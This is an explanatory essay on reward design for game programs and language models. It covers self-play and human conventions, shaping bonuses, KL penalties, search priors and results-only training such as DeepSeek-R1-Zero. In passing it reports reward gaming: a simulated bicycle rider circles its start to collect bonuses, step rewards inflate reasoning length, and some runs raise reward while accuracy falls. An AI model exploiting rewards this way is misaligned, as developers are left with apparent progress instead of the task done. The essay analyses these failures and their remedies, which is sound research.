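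### When the best strategy depends on the other players

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games have a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time will on average win as often as they lose, whatever the opponent does. Two players can find such strategies without coordinating, and each keeps the guarantee when they play each other. KataGo's defeats don't contradict this, because it had not found such a strategy for Go.

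Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. Suppose Ann can see which of Ben's two cards is safe to play, and the left and right cards are equally likely to be the safe one. She can show him only a red or a blue light. Ben then plays a card, and both players score 1 if it is safe and 0 otherwise.

| | Ben reads red as "left" | Ben reads red as "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann shows red for "left" | 1 | 0 |
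| Ann shows red for "right" | 0 | 1 |

A program that plays both roles can get a perfect score with either convention, and chance early in training determines which one it learns. Two programs trained separately will learn the same convention half the time, so they average 0.5 together, no better than if Ben ignored the light. Suppose that 90 percent of people use red for "left". A program with the same convention scores 0.9 with them, but one with the opposite convention scores 0.1, much worse than guessing, despite its perfect score in self-play.

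The human convention of using red to mean "left" is not better in itself, and no stronger player could show that it is wrong, so Premise 1 does not apply to it. An approval reward for following this convention could not raise the program's score in self-play, but could raise its score with people from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Hanabi with unfamiliar partners

Researchers study this problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on one another's hints about colour or rank. Players build five stacks, one in each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Programs trained by self-play reach superhuman scores with familiar partners, but *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that these programs easily learn private codes. For example, a hint of "blue" may tell the partner to play the first card from the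 left, whatever its colour, and a stranger has no way to guess this.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) changed self-play to discourage such codes. In Hanabi, training randomly relabels the colours for one of the two partners at the start of each game, so a convention that depends on a particular colour stops working. Suppose Ann, in the earlier example, could also point at the safe card, which would lower the score by 0.1. Ordinary self-play would choose the lights, which score 1, over pointing, which scores 0.9. If training swapped the colours for Ben in half the games, the lights would average only 0.5, and the program would learn to point.

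Hu and colleagues report that programs trained this way play Hanabi well with people and with AI systems they weren't trained with. A program can therefore learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners without copying human games. But the designers have to specify which labels are interchangeable, and relabelling removes useful conventions along with private ones. If Ann cannot point, a program trained with swapped colours scores 0.5 with people, while one that follows the usual human convention scores 0.9.

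Programs trained with relabelled colours tend to develop a convention in which a hint about a card's rank means that the card is safe to play. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes an attempt to train a partner that used colour hints instead. The researchers added 0.25 to the reward whenever the program hinted a colour, then removed the bonus and trained the program for another 24 hours. The bonus was a process reward for a particular method, meant to select a convention rather than to raise the score, but it was unreliable because repeated training runs gave inconsistent results.

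### Diplomacy among human-like players

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and an attack often succeeds only if another player's units support it. In no-press Diplomacy, the players cannot talk, so they have to communicate through their moves. Two players can combine against a third, so no strategy guarantees a fair share of the points against every group of opponents.

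Bakhtin and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. It became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, one DORA did no better than average against six programs based on human games, and one of those programs lost badly against six copies of DORA. DORA had learned to play well with others like itself, in a style very different from that of the programs that had learned from people.

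DORA did better among unfamiliar players than its rival did, so the experiment does not show that human-like play is stronger in general. Those players were also programs, not people. Still, DORA's training method was enough for superhuman play with two players but apparently not with seven.

Having more than two players does not always cause this problem. The poker program Pluribus also learned by self-play, yet it beat professionals at six-player tables. Poker players compete for the same chips and have few legitimate ways to help one another, so poker probably depends less on shared expectations than Diplomacy does.

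*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) kept self-play but added a penalty for straying too far from what a model of human players would do. Two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts, and finished first and third in the Elo ratings.

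The tournament did not include a version of Diplodocus without the penalty, so it cannot show how much the penalty helped. It does show that a program can beat strong people at Diplomacy even when training keeps it close to human play. In earlier work that the paper describes, researchers applied a similar penalty during search. Their program predicted human moves at least as well as one trained purely to imitate people, and played much better. In Go, by contrast, the network that best predicted professional moves was the weaker player.

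The penalty resembles an approval reward because it favours familiar moves regardless of the result. It can still be useful even if those moves have no special merit, because the other players expect them. Premise 2 is false as a general rule, because training towards human habits can help a learner when its success depends on people who share those habits.

### Which AI tasks resemble these games

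Writing a proof for a computer to check is more like Go than Diplomacy, because the checker accepts any valid proof, however unfamiliar the method. Programming is similar when good tests determine the result. A model that trains only on problems it generates could still develop gaps like KataGo's, because it may never generate the problems that would expose them. The danger is greatest for tasks such as defending a computer network, where an intelligent opponent looks for those gaps.

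Driving in traffic, negotiating and working on software with colleagues are more like Hanabi or Diplomacy, because familiar methods help produce good results. A car that merges in a strange but efficient way may cause an accident if other drivers misread it. A programmer who ignores a team's conventions can write code that works today but that nobody else can safely change.

Even in these games, an outcome reward might be enough if training included the right partners. If DORA had played its training games against people, it would have scored worse for moves that people misunderstood. Self-play needs far more games than people could supply, so developers use records of human play instead. They need such records more when a model trains only with copies of itself than when they can measure results with many real users.

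Some tasks belong partly to both groups. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician who wants to extend the proof also has to understand it.

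## When a reward for method changes the best strategy

The evidence from games on premise 2 is mixed, partly for a mathematical reason. Some method rewards change which strategy earns the most, so even a perfect learner settles on the wrong one. Others don't change how strategies rank and can only make learning faster or slower.

### A fixed bonus for approved moves

Let Q(a) be the value of a move a, meaning the average result if the player makes that move and then plays as well as possible. Suppose a trainer adds a fixed bonus b whenever the learner makes a move that experts approve of. The approved move then earns more than a better, unapproved one if

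b > Q(unapproved) − Q(approved)

For Joe Sylvester's 4-4 roll, TD-Gammon's play was better than the experts' by about 0.1 point. With a bonus of 0.05 for the experts' play, TD-Gammon's play would still earn about 0.05 more, but a bonus of 0.15 would put the experts' play ahead by about the same amount. Longer training would then only make the learner choose the experts' play more reliably.

The inequality also limits the loss, because a bonus can override only gaps smaller than itself. A bonus of 0.02 can lead to a loss of at most 0.02 points at any one decision. It would have preserved the experts' old play for an opening 5-2, which loses 0.0143 points, but not their old play for 5-3, which loses 0.079. A small reward for expert approval would therefore preserve small errors, but large ones could still be corrected by learning from results.

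But bonuses add up over a whole game. Suppose each approved move earns only 0.01, and the better move leads to unfamiliar positions, so that experts would approve of neither that move nor any of the learner's next fifteen. Choosing it gives up 0.16 in bonuses to gain 0.1 in results, so the learner avoids it.

A learner can also collect more bonuses by taking more steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, a study of small language models, warns that step feedback can produce overly long reasoning chains unless another part of the reward discourages them. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw an extreme case in 1998 when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

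*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a numerical example. The rider loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each move towards it. Riding one step forward and one step back therefore earns −1 + 3 − 1 = +1. A rider who repeats this for long enough earns more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

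### Bonuses that cancel

The rider no longer gains by riding in circles if each step away from the goal takes away the 3 points that a step towards it earned. Klassen's lecture explains the general version of this remedy, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999 as potential-based shaping. The trainer gives every position a number called its potential, and the bonus for a move is the change in potential.

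Let Φ(t) be the potential of the position after t moves, in a game that lasts T moves. The bonuses add up to

[Φ(1) − Φ(0)] + [Φ(2) − Φ(1)] + … + [Φ(T) − Φ(T−1)] = Φ(T) − Φ(0)

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the trainer sets the potential of every finished game to 0, the total bonus is −Φ(0), which depends only on the starting position and is therefore the same for every strategy.

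The same holds from any position s in the middle of a game. The remaining bonuses add up to −Φ(s) whatever happens next, so the value of each move a becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Here Q is a move's value without bonuses and Q′ its value with them. The bonuses lower the value of every move in a position by the same amount, so the best move stays best. Many trainers discount later rewards, multiplying them by a number γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. The bonus must then be the new potential multiplied by γ, minus the old potential, and the terms cancel as before. Klassen adds that the relation holds for every strategy, so good but imperfect strategies also keep their order. The 1999 theorem covers a single decision-maker, but the bonuses cancel whatever an opponent does, so the argument also applies to chess.

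Suppose a chess reward adds 0.1 for each pawn's worth of material the program captures and subtracts 0.1 for each pawn's worth it loses, with a rook worth the usual five pawns and a queen nine. The potential is the program's lead in material, and the settlement in the table is the final step that returns the potential to 0. Both lines of play start with material level.

| | Queen sacrifice that forces checkmate | Winning a rook, then drawing |
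|---|---|---|
| Result of the game | +1 | 0 |
| Payments for material | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Total before settlement | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Settlement at the end | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Final total | +1 | 0 |

The settlement makes the program's total reward depend only on the result of the game. Without it, the program would get more reward for drawing with an extra rook than for winning by giving up its queen.

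Rewarding captures without penalizing lost pieces distorts play much more. Exchanging a queen for a rook adds 0.5 to the program's reward, although it usually loses the game. The program might even let its opponent promote a pawn to capture the new queen for 0.9. These rewards would be harmless if the trainer subtracted them all at the end of the game, but with no penalties the program keeps them.

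An expert's opinion can also serve as a potential. In the earlier pawn-push example, the grandmasters scored the move at −0.6, a penalty the program never gets back. Suppose they instead scored the position, 0 before the push and −0.6 after it, and the trainer added only the changes in score to the program's reward. The program would lose 0.6 at once and get it back by the end of the game, so the grandmasters' mistake would not change its best strategy.

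The mistake could still slow training considerably. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for a common learning method, these bonuses have the same effect as adding the potentials to the learner's initial value estimates. Accurate potentials give the learner a head start, but it has to unlearn any errors in them. Wiewiora notes that when a learner has to find a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make the search exponentially long. An expert who undervalues a good plan could therefore keep a learner from finding it before training ends, even though the plan would still earn the most reward.

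### A penalty for leaving human play

Some trainers reward human-like play by charging the learner for departing from it. Let h(a) be the probability that a person would choose move a, and p(a) the probability that the program chooses it. The program maximises

Σ p(a) Q(a) − β Σ p(a) log(p(a)/h(a))

where Σ means a sum over all legal moves. The first sum is the program's average result. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the program plays exactly like people and grows as it departs from them. The number β sets the price of departing.

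At the best choice of probabilities, moving a little probability from one move to another gains nothing. The net gain from extra probability must therefore be the same for every move:

Q(a) − β [log(p(a)/h(a)) + 1] = the same constant for every a

Rearranging gives

p(a) = h(a) × exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where exp is the exponential function and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula for language models. The Diplomacy program Diplodocus used a version of it to choose its moves.

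Consider a move that people would play once in 10,000 times, like AlphaGo's move 37, and a familiar move that they would play 30 percent of the time. The program prefers the rare move if

0.0001 × exp(Q(rare)/β) > 0.3 × exp(Q(familiar)/β)

Dividing and taking logarithms turns this into

Q(rare) − Q(familiar) > β × log(3,000) ≈ 8β

The table applies this with values on the usual scale from −1 to +1.

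| β | Lead the rare move needs | The same lead in points per 100 games | Odds of choosing the rare move over the familiar one if it leads by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 40 | 1 to 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 4 | 7 to 1 |

With β at 0.1, the program would almost never play a brilliant but unfamiliar move unless the familiar one was disastrous. With β at 0.01, it would usually play a rare move that was moderately better than the familiar one. If people never play a move, h(a) is zero and the program would never choose it, however much better it was.

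The penalty therefore works much like the fixed bonus. Apart from a term that rewards varied play, it adds β × log h(a) to each move's value, which favours the familiar move here by 8β. It penalises slightly unusual moves much less, so a move that people play 10 percent of the time needs a value only 1.1β higher to match one they play 30 percent of the time.

Language model training often includes a similar penalty, with an earlier version of the model in place of the human player. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 used a β of 0.001. With that β, the rare move would need a lead of only 0.008. But a written solution contains thousands of small choices, and many slightly unusual choices can make the solution as a whole very unlikely.

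The formula describes the best possible outcome of training, which a real model may not reach. As β shrinks, the ideal model spreads its probability over all the correct answers in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model more easily puts nearly all its probability on a few of them. *ARMOR* explains why the penalty does little to prevent this. The penalty applies when the model writes what the earlier version would rarely write, but not when it drops approaches that the earlier version often used. The model can therefore end up with fewer familiar methods, even when the penalty is meant to preserve them.

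### A human guide that fades during search

AlphaGo also used probabilities from a network that had first trained on human moves, but it used them to decide which moves to examine. Silver and colleagues give the rule for AlphaGo Zero, which is almost the same. At each point in a simulation, the search tries the move with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is now the search's average evaluation of the move, and P(a) is the probability the network assigns to it, called the prior. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with a high prior that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

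Suppose the rare move has a prior of 0.0001, the familiar one has 0.3, and both start with the same estimated value. The rare move's second term becomes larger after the familiar move has about 3,000 visits, because 0.3/3,000 is 0.0001. If the search then finds that the rare move's value is 0.1 higher, it sends nearly all further simulations to that move. After about 3,000 more simulations, the rare move has the most visits, so the program plays it.

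That is far less of a handicap than a permanent penalty with β at 0.1, but the prior can still keep a short search from trying a good move. AlphaGo Zero gives an untried move a provisional value of 0. If the familiar move is worth +0.1 and c is 1, the search needs about a million simulations before it tries the rare one. In training it runs only 1,600 per move, so the designers replaced a quarter of the prior at the start of each search with random numbers. If the rare move gets a random value of 0.2, its prior rises to about 0.05, and the search tries it almost immediately.

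*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that this search approximately solves a problem like the one in the last section, with a penalty for departing from the prior. With N simulations, the penalty's weight falls roughly as c/√N, so a hundred times as many simulations cut it to a tenth. The penalty uses the KL divergence with p and h swapped, which penalizes rare moves less. If all the other moves are as good as the familiar one, the rare move needs a lead of about 1.3 times the weight instead of 8 times. With c at 1 and 10,000 simulations, that lead is about 0.013.

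*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measures what happens as the prior loses influence. For chess, the researchers used a version of Maia trained to imitate online players rated about 1900. For Go, they trained a network on professional games. Each program searched 50 simulations per move with different values of c, and the table shows how often its first choice matched the human's.

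| Value of c | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| No search, network alone | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

Loosening the tie to the human prior at first made the programs play more like people, presumably because people look ahead too. With some of these settings, the programs also won more than 90 percent of games against the imitation network alone. A program can therefore become both stronger and more human-like while it is weaker than the people it imitates. However, Jacob and colleagues compared strength with pure imitation, not with an engine free of human influence, so their chess and Go results don't show how much weaker the prior would make a superhuman program.

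### Rewarding progress

A step reward can also measure progress towards the result. Let μ be some fixed way of finishing the task, such as an earlier version of the program. V(s) is the average result when μ takes over at position s, and Q(s, a) is the average result when the learner first takes step a and μ then takes over. The advantage of the step is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The +0.07 for the pawn push in the earlier example was an advantage.

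Advantages cancel the way potentials do. When each step can lead to only one position, as in a written solution, the advantage is the change in V. Over the whole attempt, these changes add up to the final result minus the starting V, which no strategy can alter. With dice or an unpredictable opponent, the same is true on average. The strategy with the highest total advantage therefore gets the best results.

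Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that rewarding each move by how much it changes the chance of winning if a reference player μ took over doesn't change the best strategy. This holds for any μ, even a weak one. Suppose a learner makes a sacrifice that μ wouldn't know how to follow up. μ's chance of winning from there falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so the sacrifice earns −0.2. If the learner then finds the follow-up and the chance rises to 0.9, that move earns +0.6. A learner that maximises the total reward would make the sacrifice, while one that looked only at the next reward never would.

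Rewarding the chance of success after each step, instead of the change in that chance, can favor the wrong strategy. In an invented two-step task, the policy μ always follows plan B and succeeds 60 percent of the time. Plan A always succeeds if its second step is right, but μ rarely finds the right second step.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with μ after step 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
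| Chance of success after the right step 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total if the reward is the chance | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Total if the reward is the change, starting from 0.6 | +0.4 | 0 |

A learner rewarded for the chance of success itself chooses plan B, which is 40 percentage points less likely to succeed. Jia and colleagues prove that this mistake can reduce the reward by at least a third of the maximum.

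Their guarantee for advantages allows for small errors in measuring them, but the possible loss grows with the errors and with the number of steps. The scores often come from a process reward model, and *VeriGate* (2026) points out that such models can be biased. If the model overrates steps that look sophisticated, its errors may not cancel out, and part of the progress reward becomes an approval reward.

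### How much step feedback adds

Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from feedback on final results takes no more examples than learning from feedback on steps, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. So when the final result is enough to identify the best strategy, step feedback may not be necessary to learn it from a reasonable number of examples.

Their method starts with recorded attempts, each with a total score. It looks for a formula that gives every step a reward, choosing the one whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals. Any algorithm designed for step feedback can then use the estimated rewards. For a given strategy, the error in its estimated average score is at most a constant times

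H^1.5 × √(C × log(K/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps in an attempt, n the number of recorded attempts, K the number of candidate formulas, and δ the accepted probability that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which the new strategy makes a given move in a given position more often than the recorded attempts did.

When the number of steps H doubles, the number of examples n must grow by a factor of up to eight to keep the error the same. This growth is polynomial. Exponential growth would be far worse, because n might double with each added step.

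Earlier analyses suggested that the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the game, because they compared whole games. If a new strategy makes each of twenty choices twice as often as the players in the data did, it produces that whole game about a million times as often. But many games pass through the same position, so the ratio for any one position and move can be much smaller. Shared positions also make errors easier to detect. A formula that scores the opening too high and the ending too low may get one game's total right, but it will get the total wrong when the same ending follows a different opening.

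The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The attempts already exist, and the learner does not choose which new ones to make.
- One of the candidate formulas is the true reward.
- The recorded attempts cover the moves that a good strategy would make.
- The current position contains everything that matters for what happens next.
- The score of an attempt is the sum of its true step rewards.

These assumptions fit language models poorly. A model's position is everything it has written so far, so once two solutions diverge, they never reach the same position again. Jia and colleagues note, in discussing a related training method, that covering the steps is then equivalent to covering whole solutions, and the advantage of shared positions disappears.

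A model in reinforcement learning also produces its own attempts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar polynomial guarantee for this case under further assumptions, but they also construct an exception, a two-step problem whose reward depends on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed to learn it grows exponentially with d when learning from results, and roughly with d² when learning from step rewards.

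Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the number of examples, not computing time, and using eight times as many examples may be impractical. Ordinary training also doesn't use the method in the proof. If a solution has ten steps and a model has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right, it completes about one solution in a thousand. In a batch of a hundred attempts, usually all fail and get the same outcome reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. Accurate step feedback would distinguish attempts that failed at the second step from those that failed at the ninth.

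But useful step rewards are hard to design. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many designs tried, including scores from another language model and checks of intermediate values, was effective with any of three model sizes on two datasets.

The step rewards that Jia and colleagues compare with rewards for results are parts of the same score. Rewarding steps because people like them can make a different strategy the best one, so none of these theorems supports doing it.

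### Human guidance that leaves the best strategy in place

Guidance that isn't part of the reward cannot change which strategy earns the most reward. This includes handmade input features, initial training on human games, and practice positions chosen by people, provided the reward depends only on game results by the end of training. A search guided by a human-trained prior can also still find the best move if it runs long enough.

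Step rewards don't change the best strategy if they are accurately measured advantages. The same is true of changes in an expert's score for the position, provided the trainer sets that score to zero at the end of the game. Fixed marks for moves and permanent penalties for leaving human play are safe only if they are too small to outweigh the true differences in value between moves. A trainer can also use these marks or penalties early and reduce b or β to zero before training ends.

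Approval rewards for written reasoning usually work like fixed marks, because the model keeps the reward for each step. A developer could turn them into potentials by having the grader score the whole partial solution, rewarding only changes in that score, and setting the final score to zero. The grader's mistakes would then slow training but would not change the best strategy. The model would also have no lasting incentive to use methods that people understand, so this would not help a developer who wants readable reasoning for its own sake.

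## Language models that learn to reason from results

Premise 3 compares feedback on a language model's reasoning with training a game program towards expert judgement. One way to test this comparison is to look at models whose trainers never judged the reasoning. If human ideas about method limit language models, models that learn from results alone should reason better than models that copy worked solutions. They might also reason in ways people find strange.

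### From game programs to language models

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in researchers' understanding of a problem. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wrote that built-in knowledge helps at first, and researchers enjoy adding it, but progress then levels off.

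The essay is about what programmers build into a system, not about rewarding approved reasoning. Its chess example also fits the argument from games poorly, because Deep Blue searched an enormous number of positions but scored them with a handwritten evaluation. Its victory is therefore evidence for computation, not for learning from results.

Silver and Sutton apply the lesson directly to language models. They point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought and expect machines to find more efficient ones. A reward for readable reasoning would discourage machines from doing so.

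Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, propose going further and using rewards from the start of training. Language models usually learn to predict human text before training on rewards, which they compare to how AlphaGo learned from human games first. AlphaZero became stronger without those games, so they suspect that pretraining on text gives a model habits that later training cannot undo.

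Their complaint about human text differs from premise 1, though. They think people wrote down too little of their method, which is little reason to stop teaching it to models. A page of answers such as 3 × 4 = 12 leaves out how to multiply, so a model can learn to guess from surface patterns. They expect a model to learn better from text that spells out 4 + 4 + 4.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known experiment in training a language model on results alone is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in its 2025 paper on R1. DeepSeek trained a pretrained model on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and rewarded it only for correct answers and for following a required format. After pretraining, DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples written by people.

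For each problem the model wrote sixteen solutions. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each solution with the others in its group:

advantage of a solution = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the sixteen solutions are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every word of the correct solutions more likely, including any useless words. If all sixteen are wrong, every advantage is zero.

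Throughout training, DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. The model's average score rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent, though the first version of the paper, in January 2025, reported 71.0 percent. When the model attempted each problem many times and submitted its most common answer, it scored 86.7 percent. Its solutions also grew longer, and it more often stopped to recheck a step or try another approach, although DeepSeek did not directly reward either change.

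The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek began training R1, the version it meant people to use, with a few thousand examples in a readable, conversational style. It then added a reward for consistent language, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. When DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

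DeepSeek also published AIME scores for intermediate versions of R1. A model trained only on the readable examples scored 59.0 percent. Reinforcement learning with the language reward raised the score to 74.0, a little below R1-Zero, and the finished R1 reached 79.8 after further rounds of training. Because the versions received different amounts of training, the four-point gap with R1-Zero doesn't precisely measure how much the push for readability lowered the score. It does put a rough limit on the loss, and the finished model no longer showed any loss on this test.

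The language reward is a mild kind of approval reward, because it favours reasoning that people can read, whether or not the reasoning is right. But it concerns presentation more than method. A proof by contradiction is the same proof in English and Chinese, so a small loss in performance from sticking to one language doesn't imply that a reward for familiar proofs would also cause only a small loss.

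### Why R1-Zero is not a counterpart of AlphaGo Zero

The closer counterpart to R1-Zero is AlphaGo Master, which also started from human data, although R1-Zero's name has led people to treat it as the language-model version of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and the rules of Go, while R1-Zero began with a model already trained on trillions of words, mostly written by people, including textbooks and worked solutions. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in that training data also contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

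A language model that didn't start from text would practically never earn a first reward. Han and colleagues put the vocabulary of natural language at about 40,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. A model choosing tokens at random would write a particular sequence of five about once in 10^23 attempts. In Go, a game between two random players still ends with a winner, so even the first games carry some information.

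Han and colleagues therefore tested their idea on 9×9 Go. One program learned from scratch by self-play. Another first imitated games by a hundred top players and then trained on results, with a permanent penalty for drifting from what it had learned by imitation. This is close to the experiment that was still missing after AlphaGo Master played AlphaGo Zero.

| Opponent of the program trained from scratch | Its win rate |
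|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then results, with a penalty of 0.1 | 66% |
| Imitation, then results, with a penalty of 0.5 | 92% |

The two lower rows correspond to leads of about 115 and 425 Elo points. Both opponents had the same human start, so the difference between them comes from the penalty, as the formula for such penalties predicts. Han and colleagues report no match against a program with a human start but no penalty. They say that with unlimited training such a program could end up playing as well as the one trained from scratch. The experiment is good evidence that a lasting penalty for departing from human play weakens a Go program, but it doesn't show whether a human start alone does so.

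They argue that language models need the penalty because, without it, the models degenerate into gibberish that still earns rewards. This claim is too strong for problems with checkable answers. The training method DAPO drops the penalty, and models trained with it have done at least as well as models trained with GRPO in most of the comparisons described below.

### Absolute Zero

R1-Zero still relied on people for its problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed that dependence by having one model both set programming exercises and solve them. Each exercise has a short program, an input and an output, one of which is hidden. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce the output, or write the program from examples. Running the code shows whether the model succeeded.

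The model also earns a reward for setting useful exercises. An exercise that it always or never solves earns 0, and any other earns 1 minus the success rate. The reward is 0.875 for an exercise it solves in one attempt out of eight, and falls to 0.125 for one it solves in seven out of eight. This keeps the exercises near the limit of the model's ability, much as self-play supplies an opponent of equal strength.

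A model with seven billion weights, already specialised in code, improved from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on programming tests. It also improved from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics tests, though none of its exercises were mathematics problems. Larger models gained more, which suggests that self-set exercises work best when a model has already learned a lot. The "zero" refers to the exercises, since these models too had learned from human text and code.

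### Imitation and results on the same problems

The most direct comparison with the twins in Go trains two copies of a model on the same problems, one to imitate solutions and the other to learn from results. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) did this with four models that read both images and text. The table gives average scores on four tests of mathematics with diagrams. The training on results used DAPO.

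| Model | Before training | Imitation | Results | Imitation, then results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 47.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 56.0% | 55.9% |

Imitation worked better for the two weakest models, and training on results worked better for the strongest. Yu and colleagues attribute this to weak models more often producing groups of attempts that all fail. Starting with imitation added seven points to the weakest model's score and nothing to the strongest's. It did the strongest model no lasting harm, which counts against the idea that habits learned by imitation survive later training on results.

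The researchers took the solutions to imitate from larger models and filtered them by rejection sampling. This was closer to AlphaGo Zero learning from its own stronger search than to a matching network learning from amateurs. Imitating 2,000 examples worked about as well as training on results with 20,000. Results were also an imperfect guide, since in some runs the reward kept rising while accuracy on the mathematics tests fell.

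In a smaller test by Han and colleagues, imitation made a language model worse. The model had to pick which of four vectors was perpendicular to a given one. Training on results alone brought it to 93 percent on new problems, while imitation followed by training on results brought it to 80 percent, below the 89 percent it had scored before any training. But the examples it imitated gave only the correct option, so the model learned to answer at once, and the later training had no reasoning to improve. Because the harm came from copying answers without a method, the test has little bearing on feedback that rewards a good method.

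### Does the training add new abilities?

Self-play took AlphaGo Zero beyond anything in the human record. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that training on results does much less for language models. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compares trained models with their base models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

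In an invented example, a base model solves an easier problem in 30 percent of attempts and a harder one in 1 percent. Training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90 percent and lowers the rate on the harder one to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 15.5 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves the easier one at least once and has a 92 percent chance of solving the harder one. Its average is then 96 percent, compared with 50 percent for the trained model.

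Yue and colleagues found this pattern in many models. Trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but base models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts increased. In one comparison, a base model and its trained version each made 1,024 attempts at each of the thirty AIME problems from 2024. Both solved 19 of the problems, and the base model also solved four that the trained model did not, while the trained model solved no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

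Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, support this conclusion using a different method. They sorted a model's solutions by approach, for instance whether it checked each inequality as it went or all of them at the end. Training on results made the model use the most successful approaches more often, but the success rate of each approach often stayed about the same.

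*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with an experiment that trained models without access to correct answers. Each model solved a problem several times and was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. A model with seven billion weights improved from 58.2 to 73.6 percent on a standard mathematics test, compared with 73.8 percent when the reward used the true answers. Rewarding agreement adds no outside information, so nearly all of that gain was probably sharpening. A model with half a billion weights fell from 23.4 percent to zero because its most common answers were usually wrong, but it rose to 33.8 percent when the reward used the true answers.

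One reply to Yue and colleagues is that a base model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if another model also judged its reasoning correct, and by that measure the trained models kept their lead as attempts increased. But luck can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where guesses hardly ever pass the tests. They also read the base model's rare successes and found valid reasoning behind most of them.

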